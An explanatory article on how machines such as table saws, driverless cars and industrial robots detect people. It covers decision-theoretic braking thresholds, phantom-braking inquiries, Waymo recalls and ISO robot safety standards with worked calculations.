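Some table saws detect people by a much simpler sign, the body's effect on an electrical signal. The saw puts a small signal on the blade and monitors it. Dry wood hardly affects the signal, but a human body conducts electricity and can store charge, so the signal drops when skin touches the blade. In the best-known design, made by SawStop, a spring then drives a block of aluminium into the teeth. The company says this stops the blade within about five milliseconds.

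A hand moving towards the blade at 30 centimetres per second travels 1.5 millimetres in that time, so the usual result is a small cut instead of a lost finger. At one metre per second it travels 5 millimetres, enough to cause a serious wound. The saw cannot prevent the first contact, and a non-conductive glove delays detection until the teeth have cut through it.

The saw detects an electrical property of the hand rather than life, so salesmen can demonstrate it with a sausage. Very wet wood or metal can also trigger the brake. After each false alarm the owner must replace the brake cartridge and often the blade, so the saw has a setting that turns the protection off for such materials. The method is dependable because almost everything the saw is supposed to cut differs electrically from a hand. Cars have no equivalent method because they must react long before they touch anyone.

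### Which human cues have helped machines

The clearest case of a finding about living movement that has worked in a machine is the relation between speed and curvature, which the robot iCub uses to direct its gaze. This helps iCub attend to people, but does not show that it injures fewer of them. The robot Cog also used a human cue when it classified paths, and this was not tested for safety either.

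Duyck and colleagues showed that training a network with lookalikes makes it resemble the human visual system more closely. Its correlation with activity in the front of the object area rose from 0.08 to 0.18. They did not test whether the retrained network detected people any better, and a network that resembles the brain more closely could also mistake more statues and posters for people.

Radar and human vision both respond to a walker's feet, but the similarity is only an analogy. Radar measures how fast the feet approach, whereas Troje's viewers relied on vertical acceleration. The radar's design comes from the physics of reflected waves, and it would work just as well if people couldn't recognize walkers by their feet. Breathing radar, thermal cameras and table saws aren't based on human perception either, since nobody can see a stranger breathing in the dark or feel the charge on a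 saw blade.

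## When an uncertain object should be treated as a person

Radar echoes, body heat and movement can raise or lower the probability that a shape in the road is a person, but they rarely establish whether it is one before a machine has to act. Under decision theory, the machine should react when the expected harm of ignoring a person is greater than the expected harm of reacting to nothing. This usually means reacting at a probability well below the one that would make "person" the most likely label.

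### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the object is a person, H the harm that reacting would prevent if it is one, and F the cost of reacting if it is not. On average, reacting prevents pH of harm and wastes (1 − p)F, so the machine should react when

pH > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + H)

Suppose that hitting a pedestrian counts as 10,000 units of harm and a needless hard stop as 10. The car should then brake hard whenever the probability that an object is a pedestrian exceeds 10 ÷ 10,010, or about 0.001. It should brake even if the object is 99.8% likely to be a cardboard box and 0.2% likely to be a pedestrian. In 1,000 stops at a probability of 0.001, about 999 are needless and cause 9,990 units of harm, while the one that saves a pedestrian prevents 10,000.

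Engineers call this approach cost-sensitive classification. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) shows that the threshold for any choice between two classes depends only on one ratio, here H to F. His example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. Standard learning methods aim for the most correct answers, so they in effect use a threshold of 0.5, which is 500 times too high for the car in this example.

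Elkan also warns that designers must measure all losses from the same baseline. One well-known loan dataset assigns a loss of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although either refusal changes the bank's cash by the same amount. A car designer would make the same mistake by assigning a loss of 10 to a needless hard stop and 0 to a necessary one, because both throw the passengers against their seat belts. H should therefore be 9,990 here, the harm prevented minus the loss from stopping. The correction barely changes this threshold, but it matters when the two amounts are closer.

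### Why slowing down early is often better

A gentle slowdown causes less harm than a hard stop. If it causes 1 unit of harm and begins early enough to prevent as much harm as a hard stop would, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.0001.

Slowing will often prevent only part of the harm. The table is based on the assumption that slowing prevents half the harm and hard braking prevents all of it. It includes the drawbacks of slowing or braking whether or not the object is a person.

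| Probability of a person | Carry on | Slow gently | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.005 | 50 | 26 | 10 |

*Expected cost of each action, in the same invented units.*

If the probability that an object is a person is 0.001, braking hard and carrying on each have an expected loss of 10, while slowing gently has an expected loss of 6. With all three actions available, the car should start to slow at a probability of 0.0002 and brake hard at 0.0018. It therefore reacts to more objects than a car that can only brake hard or carry on, but brakes hard for fewer of them.

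Slowing also gives the car more time to identify the object. A car that slows from 25 to 20 mph needs 36% less distance to stop, and its cameras record more frames before it must brake to a stop. Those frames may show whether the object is a box or a woman carrying one.

A graded response only works if the machine has time for it. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* discusses an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not certainly a lion. Investigating first would be more accurate but might be fatally slow, which is one explanation for why panic is all-or-nothing. A car that first detects a child ten metres ahead faces the same risk if it waits for more evidence before responding.

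Slowing down can also be too weak a response. Waymo recalled its software in May 2026 because its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on faster roads that they might be unable to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). If the danger remains, the software has to stop the car.

### The option to reject a classification

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the optimal rule for a related problem, in which a classifier may decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, and p is the probability that the object is a person. With two classes, the classifier should answer "person" if p is above 1 − c, answer "object" if p is below c, and decline in between. At c = 0.2, it declines when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If c is above 0.5, the classifier should never decline, because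 guessing the more likely class has a lower expected penalty.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to decline to make a prediction. An example may be ambiguous, like a woman half hidden by a large box, or it may be unlike anything in the training data, like someone in a mascot costume. A separate filter can catch unfamiliar examples by comparing them with the training data before they reach the classifier.

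When a hospital's classifier declines to label a case, a doctor can review it. A moving car can't wait for a review, so its software needs to pair "unidentified" with an action. Uber's test car in Tempe and Cruise's software could both leave an object unidentified, but Uber's car mostly ignored objects labelled "other", while Cruise's software braked for an unidentified obstacle, which could protect a pedestrian.

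### Smoke detectors and panic attacks

Biologists have used the same reasoning to explain why animals often react when there is no danger. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that panic, pain, vomiting and coughing do little harm compared with the disasters they can prevent, so a well-adjusted body will produce many false alarms. If fleeing uses 100 calories and prevents a lion attack equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should flee from any noise that is at least 1% likely to come from a lion. His formula divides the loss from responding by the loss from not responding to a real danger. It gives the same threshold as F ÷ (F + H) if H excludes the calories used in fleeing, since 100 ÷ (100 + 9,900) is also 1%.

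Nesse adds that 99% of the responses will be false alarms, but that holds only for noises exactly at the threshold. An animal will also flee from louder noises, which are much more likely to be lions, so the overall share of false alarms is lower.

Haselton and Buss applied a related argument to human judgement in their error management theory, published in 2000. If one kind of mistake usually did our ancestors more harm than the other, natural selection may have favoured minds that lean towards the less harmful one. For example, mistaking a stick for a snake usually does less harm than failing to notice a real snake.

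People may have to believe they see a snake before they jump, but a machine can keep its estimate separate from its action. Elkan recommends training a classifier on the data as they are and weighing the harm of each kind of error afterwards. Otherwise, engineers may allow for the same harm twice. If they inflate every probability tenfold and also use the 0.001 threshold, the car will brake hard for objects whose true probability of being a person is 0.0001, and the expected harm from braking will be ten times the expected benefit.

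### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule assumes that p is correct, but a detector's score may be far from the true probability even if the detector ranks objects in the right order.

Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of people and roadside objects, but only one in 1,000 things it examines on the road is a person. Elkan proves a formula for correcting the score. In this case it divides the odds by 999, so a score of 0.5 means a true probability of 0.001. If a designer wanted the car to brake for anything with at least a 0.001 probability of being a person, but applied that threshold to the raw score, the car would brake for objects with as little as a one-in-a-million chance of being a person.

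Correcting a score for how common people are works only if the people and objects on the road look like those in the training data. The correction therefore fails for the people most at risk of being mislabeled. If the training photographs contain no wheelchairs, a low score for a wheelchair user results from that omission, and the correction cannot fix it.

Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is inappropriate when a model estimates its scores from data, as nearly all models do. They prefer to set the threshold from error rates measured at different settings. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class, which can help when scores are less accurate for some classes than others. But setting each extra threshold requires data, which are scarcest for unusual people.

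Some errors in p, the estimated probability that an object is a person, are harmless. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine only has to determine which side of the threshold p is on. With a threshold of 0.001, a car should brake whether the true figure is 0.02 or 0.6. Showing that p is low enough for the car to keep going is harder. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 3,000 similar objects, none of them a person, to show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001. They would have to repeat this for each kind of object and lighting.

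This is a good argument for the conservative default. If engineers can't show that an unfamiliar object is safe to ignore, the machine should at least slow down for it, whatever its score. The default doesn't protect a person the sensors don't detect.

### How many false alarms to expect

People are rare among the uncertain shapes a car detects, so a low threshold will produce many needless reactions. But if the probabilities are correct and the car stops hard only for objects with at least a 0.001 chance of being a person, it will make at most 999 needless stops for every useful one, on average.

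If a car would otherwise fail to recognize one person every 100,000 miles, the rule causes at most about 1,000 needless hard stops over that distance, or one every 100 miles. When the car can also slow gently and the threshold for hard braking is 0.0018, it makes at most about one needless hard stop every 180 miles, plus the slowdowns. If it stops needlessly much more often than this, its scores are too high or it is encountering more people than the engineers assumed.

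Most passengers would find even one needless hard stop every 180 miles too many, and only better sensing could reduce these stops without leaving more people undetected.

### What needless braking has done on US roads

Sudden braking can hurt passengers and cause a rear-end crash. In a complaint quoted by Carrier Management, one Honda owner said the car came to a complete stop on an interstate for no reason and was hit from behind, and that two people were hurt.

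NHTSA has opened several inquiries into needless braking. Its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers the Honda Insight and Passport, and a 2024 file with the same title covers the Volkswagen Atlas. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers Daimler trucks, and *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers Teslas. Carrier Management gives the agency's totals from April 2024 for the Honda CR-V and Accord.

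| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Crashes | Injury incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 3 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | 101,066 | 187 | 1 | 4 |
| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |

*Reports are allegations that may relate to the defect. One of the truck reports involved a death.*

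The CR-V and Accord inquiry has about twice as many injury incidents as crashes, so the braking itself may have hurt some people. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. According to NHTSA, many owners wrote that dealers could not reproduce the problem or told them it was normal.

These counts give a rough estimate of F. Suppose a crash caused by needless braking does a tenth as much harm as hitting a pedestrian, or 1,000 units. About 1.6% of the CR-V and Accord reports involved a crash, so F is 16 and the threshold is 0.16%. For the trucks, the share is 6.9%, so F is 69 and the threshold is 0.7%. Both thresholds are below 1%, and even these are probably too high, since drivers are more likely to report a crash than a harmless jolt. Needless braking does real harm, but on these assumptions it doesn't do enough to justify waiting until a person is the most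 likely explanation.

The Tesla inquiry shows how much it matters how a car reacts. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown, and the cars did not stop completely. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the inquiry in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but it did not conclude that the cars were free of a defect.

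This is encouraging evidence for partial slowdowns, but it comes from cars with a driver ready to override the slowdown by pressing the accelerator. A driverless car would have nobody to do that. The inquiry also concerned cruise control and driver assistance rather than emergency braking, so its figures are not directly comparable with Honda's.

The number of reports depends heavily on where investigators look. NHTSA had 354 complaints when it opened the Tesla inquiry (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). By the end of the inquiry, the agency had 1,182 of its own and 25,731 from Tesla's records, with some duplicates. Complaints also rose after recalls and news coverage. In February and March 2022, Tesla released updates aimed at the problem, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025.

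False alarm rates also vary between systems on the same vehicle. Daimler sold its trucks with several braking systems, and the one called OnGuard had a significantly lower rate of claims than the three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance. OnGuard may be better designed, but it may also brake less readily for real hazards, which a count of needless stops doesn't measure.

A car can lower F by checking what is behind it. If the road behind is empty, a hard stop causes little more than discomfort, so the threshold should be lower than when a truck is close behind.

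### Machines that people switch off

A more sensitive setting can protect fewer people if its false alarms lead workers to turn the system off. Suppose the setting detects 99% of people when the system is on, but workers turn it off a tenth of the time. It then detects about 89% overall, fewer than a less sensitive setting that detects 95% and stays on.

The basic rule overlooks this because it treats each false alarm as a separate event. F should also include the protection people lose later if the alarm makes them less willing to use the system or follow its safety steps, as may have happened at the bottling plant. Tesla drivers who learned to press the accelerator at every unexplained slowdown might do the same when the car slows for a pedestrian.

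Designers sometimes respond to false alarms by suppressing the system's reaction, as Uber did with its one-second delay. It is usually better to make false alarms less disruptive. Workers have less reason to disable a warehouse vehicle that slows to a crawl for an uncertain shape than one that stops and needs a manual reset. Measuring only how well the sensitive setting detects people won't reveal this problem, because the protection is lost during the hours when the system is off.

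### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Stopping may fail to protect the person, and the rule so far does not cover those cases. A robot arm that has already pressed someone against a conveyor should release them rather than stop, and a car that stops on a railway crossing puts its passengers in danger.

The remedy is for the software to list the available actions and choose the one with the lowest expected harm, as in the table for slowing and braking. For each action, it multiplies the harm in each possible situation by that situation's probability and adds the results. It evaluates stopping in the same way as the other actions. On a fast road with traffic close behind, changing lanes or slowing gradually may be safer than stopping.

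Rules that discourage stopping are also risky. In December 2025 Waymo recalled software that let cars stopped for a school bus start moving before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or withdrawn its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from impeding priority vehicles, so the software was designed to clear the way as well as to wait. If software applies a high penalty for blocking traffic, that penalty can outweigh the risk that an unseen child will step out from behind the bus.

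### The utility pole in Phoenix

A machine can estimate p well and still choose wrongly if its value for H is wrong. On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. It was travelling at 8 mph, according to Gizmodo. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo recalled the software and maps in all 672 of its driverless cars.

Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists four conditions for a collision between one of its cars and a pole. The pole is within the road's boundaries, and the map shows no hard edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception system gives the pole a low "damage score". The pole is in the car's intended path, and there is nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

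The filing does not define the damage score or state that the software mislabelled the pole. The score's name suggests that it estimates how much harm a collision would do, which is close to H. If so, the software could have detected an object with full confidence and still let the car drive into it, because the estimated damage was low.

Acting only on the likeliest label is much more dangerous when the object could be a person. Suppose the software gives an object a 99% chance of being a plastic bag and a 1% chance of being a crouching child, and it counts hitting a child as 10,000 units of damage and a hard stop as 10. If it considers only the likeliest label, it calculates almost no damage and drives on. If it weights the damage for each label by its probability, the child alone adds 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 units, ten times the damage of a hard stop, so it brakes.

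Averaging also fails if the software is wrongly certain that the child is a bag, because the harm it assigns then depends entirely on that label. Setting a minimum damage score for anything the machine can't confirm as harmless would limit the error.

Waymo's fix raised the damage score for poles and added hard road edges near them to the company's maps, according to The Drive's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher Damage Score*. The higher score helps only if the software recognises an object as a pole or something similar. The road edge keeps the car away whatever score the object gets, but a map can't include a pedestrian who has just arrived.

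### Who chooses the costs

To apply the rule, a machine has to estimate both the costs and the probabilities, which may differ from case to case, as Elkan noted in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (2001). For example, by AAA's figures on pedestrian injuries, H is about 2.6 times as large at 30 mph as at 20 mph, so the threshold at 30 mph should be the 20 mph threshold divided by about 2.6.

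Measurements can improve these estimates, but somebody still has to decide how many needless stops are worth one prevented injury. With F at 10, setting H at 1,000 gives a threshold of about 0.01, and setting it at 100,000 gives about 0.0001. Either choice is consistent with decision theory. Passengers and following drivers bear most of F, while the pedestrian bears H. A company hears from its passengers when a car brakes needlessly, but seldom from a pedestrian who was nearly hit.

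Regulators can make part of the choice by requiring cars to brake. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say* (2024) reports carmakers' warning that the US emergency-braking standard will have this effect. AAA's Greg Brannon replied that consumers would have to accept imperfect technology and that carmakers would have to get used to taking it a little further. He accepts some extra false alarms to protect pedestrians but doesn't specify how many.

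## Safety standards for robots and learned perception

Most factory safety standards require the builder to guard a space around the machine and make the machine stop when anything enters that space, regardless of how likely it is to be a person. A worker who is crouching, carrying a box or wearing reflective strips therefore gets the same protection as anyone else.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main standards for robots. They are voluntary, but in Europe a manufacturer can use a recognised standard to show that a machine complies with the law. Newer documents cover software that learns from data to recognise people. Developers mostly meet these by following a process or arguing that the product is safe, and none of the documents sets a single minimum detection rate for people.

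### Stopping for whatever enters

The oldest safeguard is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when somebody opens it. Where people often need to enter, builders may replace part of the fence with a light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes how the robot stops once something crosses the beams, before a person can reach it.

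A laser scanner can do the same job without a fixed opening. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) covers robot cells in which a scanner monitors two fields around the arm. The robot slows when someone enters the outer warning field and stops when they enter the inner protective field.

The safeguard also has to control the restart. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) lets automatic machines restart by themselves if this creates no hazard. It also requires protective devices that prevent moving parts from starting while an operator can reach them. The vehicle in the bottling-plant death would have had trouble meeting that requirement.

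Standards also specify how reliable these safeguards must be. ISO 13849-1 defines performance levels, from a to e, for safety functions, which are functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury. The level depends partly on how often the function would fail dangerously. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites an emergency-stop circuit at level e with an expected 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 15,500 years of continuous use.

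That figure covers faults such as a sticking switch, but not cases where a working sensor fails to detect a person. This omission hardly matters for a light curtain, because any body that crosses it blocks a beam, but it is serious for a camera with a neural network, which can miss a child even when every component works.

Testing a network to the same standard would also take far too long. Level d, a common requirement for robots, allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. To show with 95% confidence that a detector met this limit, engineers would need three million hours of testing without a dangerous miss, according to the rule of three. With one machine, that would take about 340 years.

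### The main robot standards

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, with Part 1 for robot manufacturers and Part 2 for the companies that install robots and build the cells around them. The 2011 editions did not deal with robots that share a space with workers, so ISO added a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes the nearly eight-year revision that brought these requirements into the main standard.

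Part 2 no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition, explains that only an application can be collaborative. An arm that is harmless with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a knife. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that Part 1 now requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

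ISO 13855 gives the distance between a safeguard and the danger it guards against. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks, including many warehouse vehicles, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch things or help people walk.

None of the four standards sets a detection rate for real people. ISO 3691-4 comes closest by specifying two test cylinders that a truck's sensors must detect. One lies on the floor like a body and is 200 millimetres thick and 600 millimetres long. The other stands upright like a lower leg and is 70 millimetres thick and 400 millimetres tall. The leg cylinder's thickness probably explains the 70-millimetre threshold on MiR's robot. A vehicle could pass both tests and still drive over a foot, which is much lower than either cylinder.

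### How far away the robot must stop

For a light curtain, ISO 13855 uses

S = K × T + C

where S is the minimum distance from the curtain to the danger, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time the machine takes to detect the person and stop. C allows for how far a hand or arm can get past the curtain before it is detected. K is 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 for a reaching arm. If the smallest object the curtain can detect is d millimetres thick, C is 8(d − 14) millimetres. A curtain that detects 30-millimetre objects must therefore stand 128 millimetres further away.

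The calculation needs more terms when the robot can also move towards the person. The protective separation distance, which ISO 10218-2 took over from ISO/TS 15066, is

Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Zᵣ

*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) defines each term. The table applies the formula to a person walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop.

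| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | Person's travel until the robot is still | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.4) | 0.96 |
| Sᵣ | Robot's travel before it brakes | 1 × 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Sₛ | Robot's travel while it brakes | 1 × 0.4 ÷ 2 | 0.20 |
| C | How far a body part can intrude before detection | 1.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 | 1.12 |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's position | Assumed | 0.10 |
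| Zᵣ | Uncertainty in the robot's position | Assumed | 0.01 |
| Sₚ | Protective separation distance | Sum | 2.59 |

The stopping distance, Sₛ, assumes steady braking, so the robot's average speed while stopping is half its initial speed. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses the same average. If the robot kept its full speed until the last instant, Sₛ would be 0.40 metres.

C is large because this example uses a scanner that monitors a horizontal plane 0.2 metres above the floor. When the scanner first detects a person's legs, the person may already be leaning forward with an arm stretched out. The usual allowance in ISO 13855 is 1.2 − 0.4H metres, but at least 0.85 metres, where H is the height of the plane in metres.

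Movement accounts for 1.36 metres of the total, most of it the person's own walking. Cutting the reaction time from 0.2 to 0.1 seconds saves 0.26 metres, of which 0.16 is the person's travel.

### Slowing down as a person approaches

A robot that measures its distance from a person continuously can slow down and keep working. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges the distance formula to give the highest speed a robot may have:

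v = √(vₕ² + (aTᵣ)² + 2a(S − C)) − aTᵣ − vₕ

Here vₕ is the person's speed, a is the robot's braking deceleration, Tᵣ is its reaction time, S is the current distance, and C is the sum of the uncertainty allowances.

The robot in the example brakes at 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 metres per second squared. Under the formula, it can move at the full 1 metre per second if 1.36 metres remain after the allowances, and at about 0.5 metres per second if 0.8 metres remain. At 0.32 metres, it must be stationary.

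The cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* use a simpler rule, raising robot speed linearly from zero at the edge of the protective field to normal at the edge of the warning field. With those edges at 0.32 and 1.36 metres, the rule would give 0.5 metres per second at the midpoint, where the formula permits 0.55. The simpler rule is therefore slightly more cautious, as long as both edges are set correctly.

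Published separation distances need checking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a separation of only 0.236 metres for an arm moving at 5 metres per second, before allowing for intrusion and uncertainty about the person. It assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and travels 0.05 metres while stopping. But steady braking from that speed in 0.1 seconds would take 0.25 metres (5 × 0.1 ÷ 2), which raises the separation to about 0.44 metres.

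The formula also fails if its assumptions about the person are wrong. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.8 metres before the robot in the table stopped, nearly twice the distance the formula allows. Another assumption is that the person starts outside the protected space, so the formula couldn't have helped the technician in Goseong if he was already within reach of the arm when it began to move.

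### Force limits

ISO/TS 15066 set limits on force and pressure for robots that work so close to people that contact is likely. The limits vary by body part and are based largely on when people start to feel pain. A robot that stays within them protects people even when it fails to recognise them, because the limits don't depend on how its software classifies what it touches.

The 2016 limits for the chest were 140 newtons if the robot traps a person and 280 newtons for a brief impact from which the person can move away. The specification also gave a simple model for turning a force into a speed. It treats the body as a mass on a spring, and assumes that the spring absorbs all the energy of the impact:

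½μv² = F² ÷ 2k, so v = F ÷ √(μk)

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is 1 ÷ (1/mₕ + 1/mᵣ), where mₕ is the mass of the body part and mᵣ is the robot's moving mass. For the chest, the specification used a force limit of 280 newtons, a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the robot's moving mass is 10 kilograms, μ is 8 kilograms and the highest permitted speed is 280 ÷ √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 metres per second.

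At 1 metre per second, the same robot would hit the chest with about 450 newtons, well over the limit. Its builder can slow it down or keep people away from it. A palletising arm with a moving mass of 50 kilograms would have to slow to about 0.38 metres per second, which is too slow for many jobs.

The limits don't make every contact safe. A sharp tool can cause a serious wound even at low force, and the specification didn't permit brief impacts to the face or skull. Grippers are a particular problem because one that closes on a forearm instead of a box may squeeze it with the full force needed for the box. The builder has to limit that force as well.

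In the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the annex on separation distance is binding, but the annex on contact limits is only informative. Part 1 now divides robots into two classes and includes a test of the maximum force that robots in the lower class can exert, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an overview from ANSI, the US standards institute.

### Letting goods through

A robot that stacks pallets has to let them in and out, so a light curtain across its conveyor would stop it every few minutes. Builders solve this with muting. The control system automatically ignores the curtain briefly while goods pass through, so it has to distinguish pallets from people.

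Most muting systems distinguish pallets from people by size and timing. If two extra beams cross the conveyor one metre apart, a pallet 1.2 metres long blocks both at once, and the system mutes the light curtain. Someone walking along the conveyor usually blocks one beam and then the other, so the curtain stays active and stops the robot.

This is a crude classifier, and it can make the same kind of mistake as a neural network. A worker pushing a long trolley blocks both beams, as do two workers walking one behind the other. Someone could also follow a pallet through or squeeze past it while the curtain is off. Builders can narrow the opening so that a pallet nearly fills it, mute the curtain only while the conveyor is moving in the right direction, and limit how long muting lasts.

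ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on muting and on overriding protective equipment, and an annex on safeguarding the points where material enters and leaves. The basic difficulty remains, because a robot cell that stops for everything can't receive pallets. A camera that recognised people might detect someone riding on a pallet. But if the system muted the light curtain whenever the camera labelled an object "pallet", a wrong label could remove the protection.

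### Robots among the public

ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces where the public has restricted access or none, and where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes medical robots, household products and service robots that the public can access. It therefore didn't cover the security robot that collided with a toddler in a shopping centre.

ISO 13482 covers some of these machines. It requires designers to make wrong decisions by the robot less likely or to limit the harm they can do. A designer could, for example, keep a care robot light and slow so that it does less harm if it mistakes a person for furniture. But the manufacturer's own risk assessment determines how good the robot's detection has to be.

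Simple guarding works less well in public. A shop can't fence customers out, and a robot that stops whenever anyone comes within 2.6 metres will hardly move. Children may also climb on the robot or lie down in front of it. ISO has begun work on safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. *Robotics — Safety requirements*, an entry from Albania's standards body, DPS, lists that document as a working draft in January 2026.

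### Legged robots can fall when they stop

Most safety systems make a machine safe by cutting its power. This doesn't work for a two-legged robot, which needs power to stay upright and may fall on the person the shutdown was supposed to protect. Ding and colleagues, who work for Siemens, call this the "fail-passive gap".

A cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres surrounded a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes between two points. Conveyors blocked most of the perimeter, and a light curtain covered the open side. When someone crossed the curtain, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio, and the robot's balancing software brought it to a standstill.

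Conventional methods can assess the curtain and the controller, but not yet the balancing software, which ran on an ordinary computer with no safety rating. The software's response also depends on when the stop command arrives. A robot with one foot in the air may have to finish its step before it can stand still, and stopping it too abruptly could tip it over.

In 12 trials, Ding and colleagues cut communication with the robot in four ways, and each time it came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 trials without a fall can't rule out a true fall rate as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence.

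The slow stop also needs a lot of space. The researchers give a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds, during which a person walks 1.76 metres, more than the length of the cell's shorter side. That figure appears to assume the normal radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds. If the delay reached the 192 milliseconds that the system allows before declaring the connection lost, the response would take about 1.27 seconds and the person would walk 2 metres. The robot may also be walking towards the person.

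The EU Regulation generally requires a machine to cut power to its motors after a stop, but it lets the motors stay powered if the machine monitors and maintains the stop. A standing humanoid could use that exception, but its manufacturer would still have to show that the balancing software was reliable enough.

Existing standards offer little help. IEEE (2025), a professional body for engineers, finds that most assume a robot is fixed in place or stable without active control. An ISO proposal for a new standard notes that ISO 3691-4 excludes actively balanced machines, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces.

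The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. By mid-2026 it was a committee draft, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, so experts were still reviewing the text. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from Novanta, a robot component maker that takes part in the working group, reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that started in January 2026.

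ISO 25785-1 will not apply in homes, or in shops and other places open to the public. A second part, on installing these robots in workplaces, will come later.

China may produce its own rules sooner. A government draft from August 2026 proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including standards for testing and safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The proposed standards also cover matters such as identification codes, so the total doesn't show how many concern safety.

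### What the standards for learned perception require

Reliability figures for components don't include cases where a learned detector misses a person, so standards bodies have published several further documents, most of them for road vehicles.

| Document | Main use | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | A process, with targets set by the developer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | A process and a supporting argument |
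| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles and similar products | An argument |
| IEC TS 62998 | Sensors that protect people near machines | A process that includes proof of stated detection ability |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions generally | Guidance only |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU | Legal safety requirements and, for some AI, an outside assessment |

ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiency, the kind of hazard that Exponent found in the Cruise crash. Developers classify driving situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or safe. They try to make the known hazardous situations safe and look for unknown ones through testing. For example, after Kidd and Spivey's track test, a carmaker that didn't know its system ignored people in reflective strips has a known hazard to deal with.

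The developer also chooses a level of risk to accept and decides how to show that the vehicle meets it. Suppose a company accepts one injury per 100 million miles to a pedestrian the vehicle fails to recognize. By the rule of three, it would need 300 million miles without such an injury to demonstrate this from road driving alone. That is more than Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. Developers must therefore rely heavily on simulations and track tests, whose results may not fully carry over to the road.

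ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies a similar approach to AI components. It covers the whole life of a model, from the choice of training data to monitoring on the road. A developer has to specify what the training data should contain and check that the data meet the specification. This check could reveal, before training starts, that the data include too few children or wheelchair users, but only if the developer included these groups in the specification.

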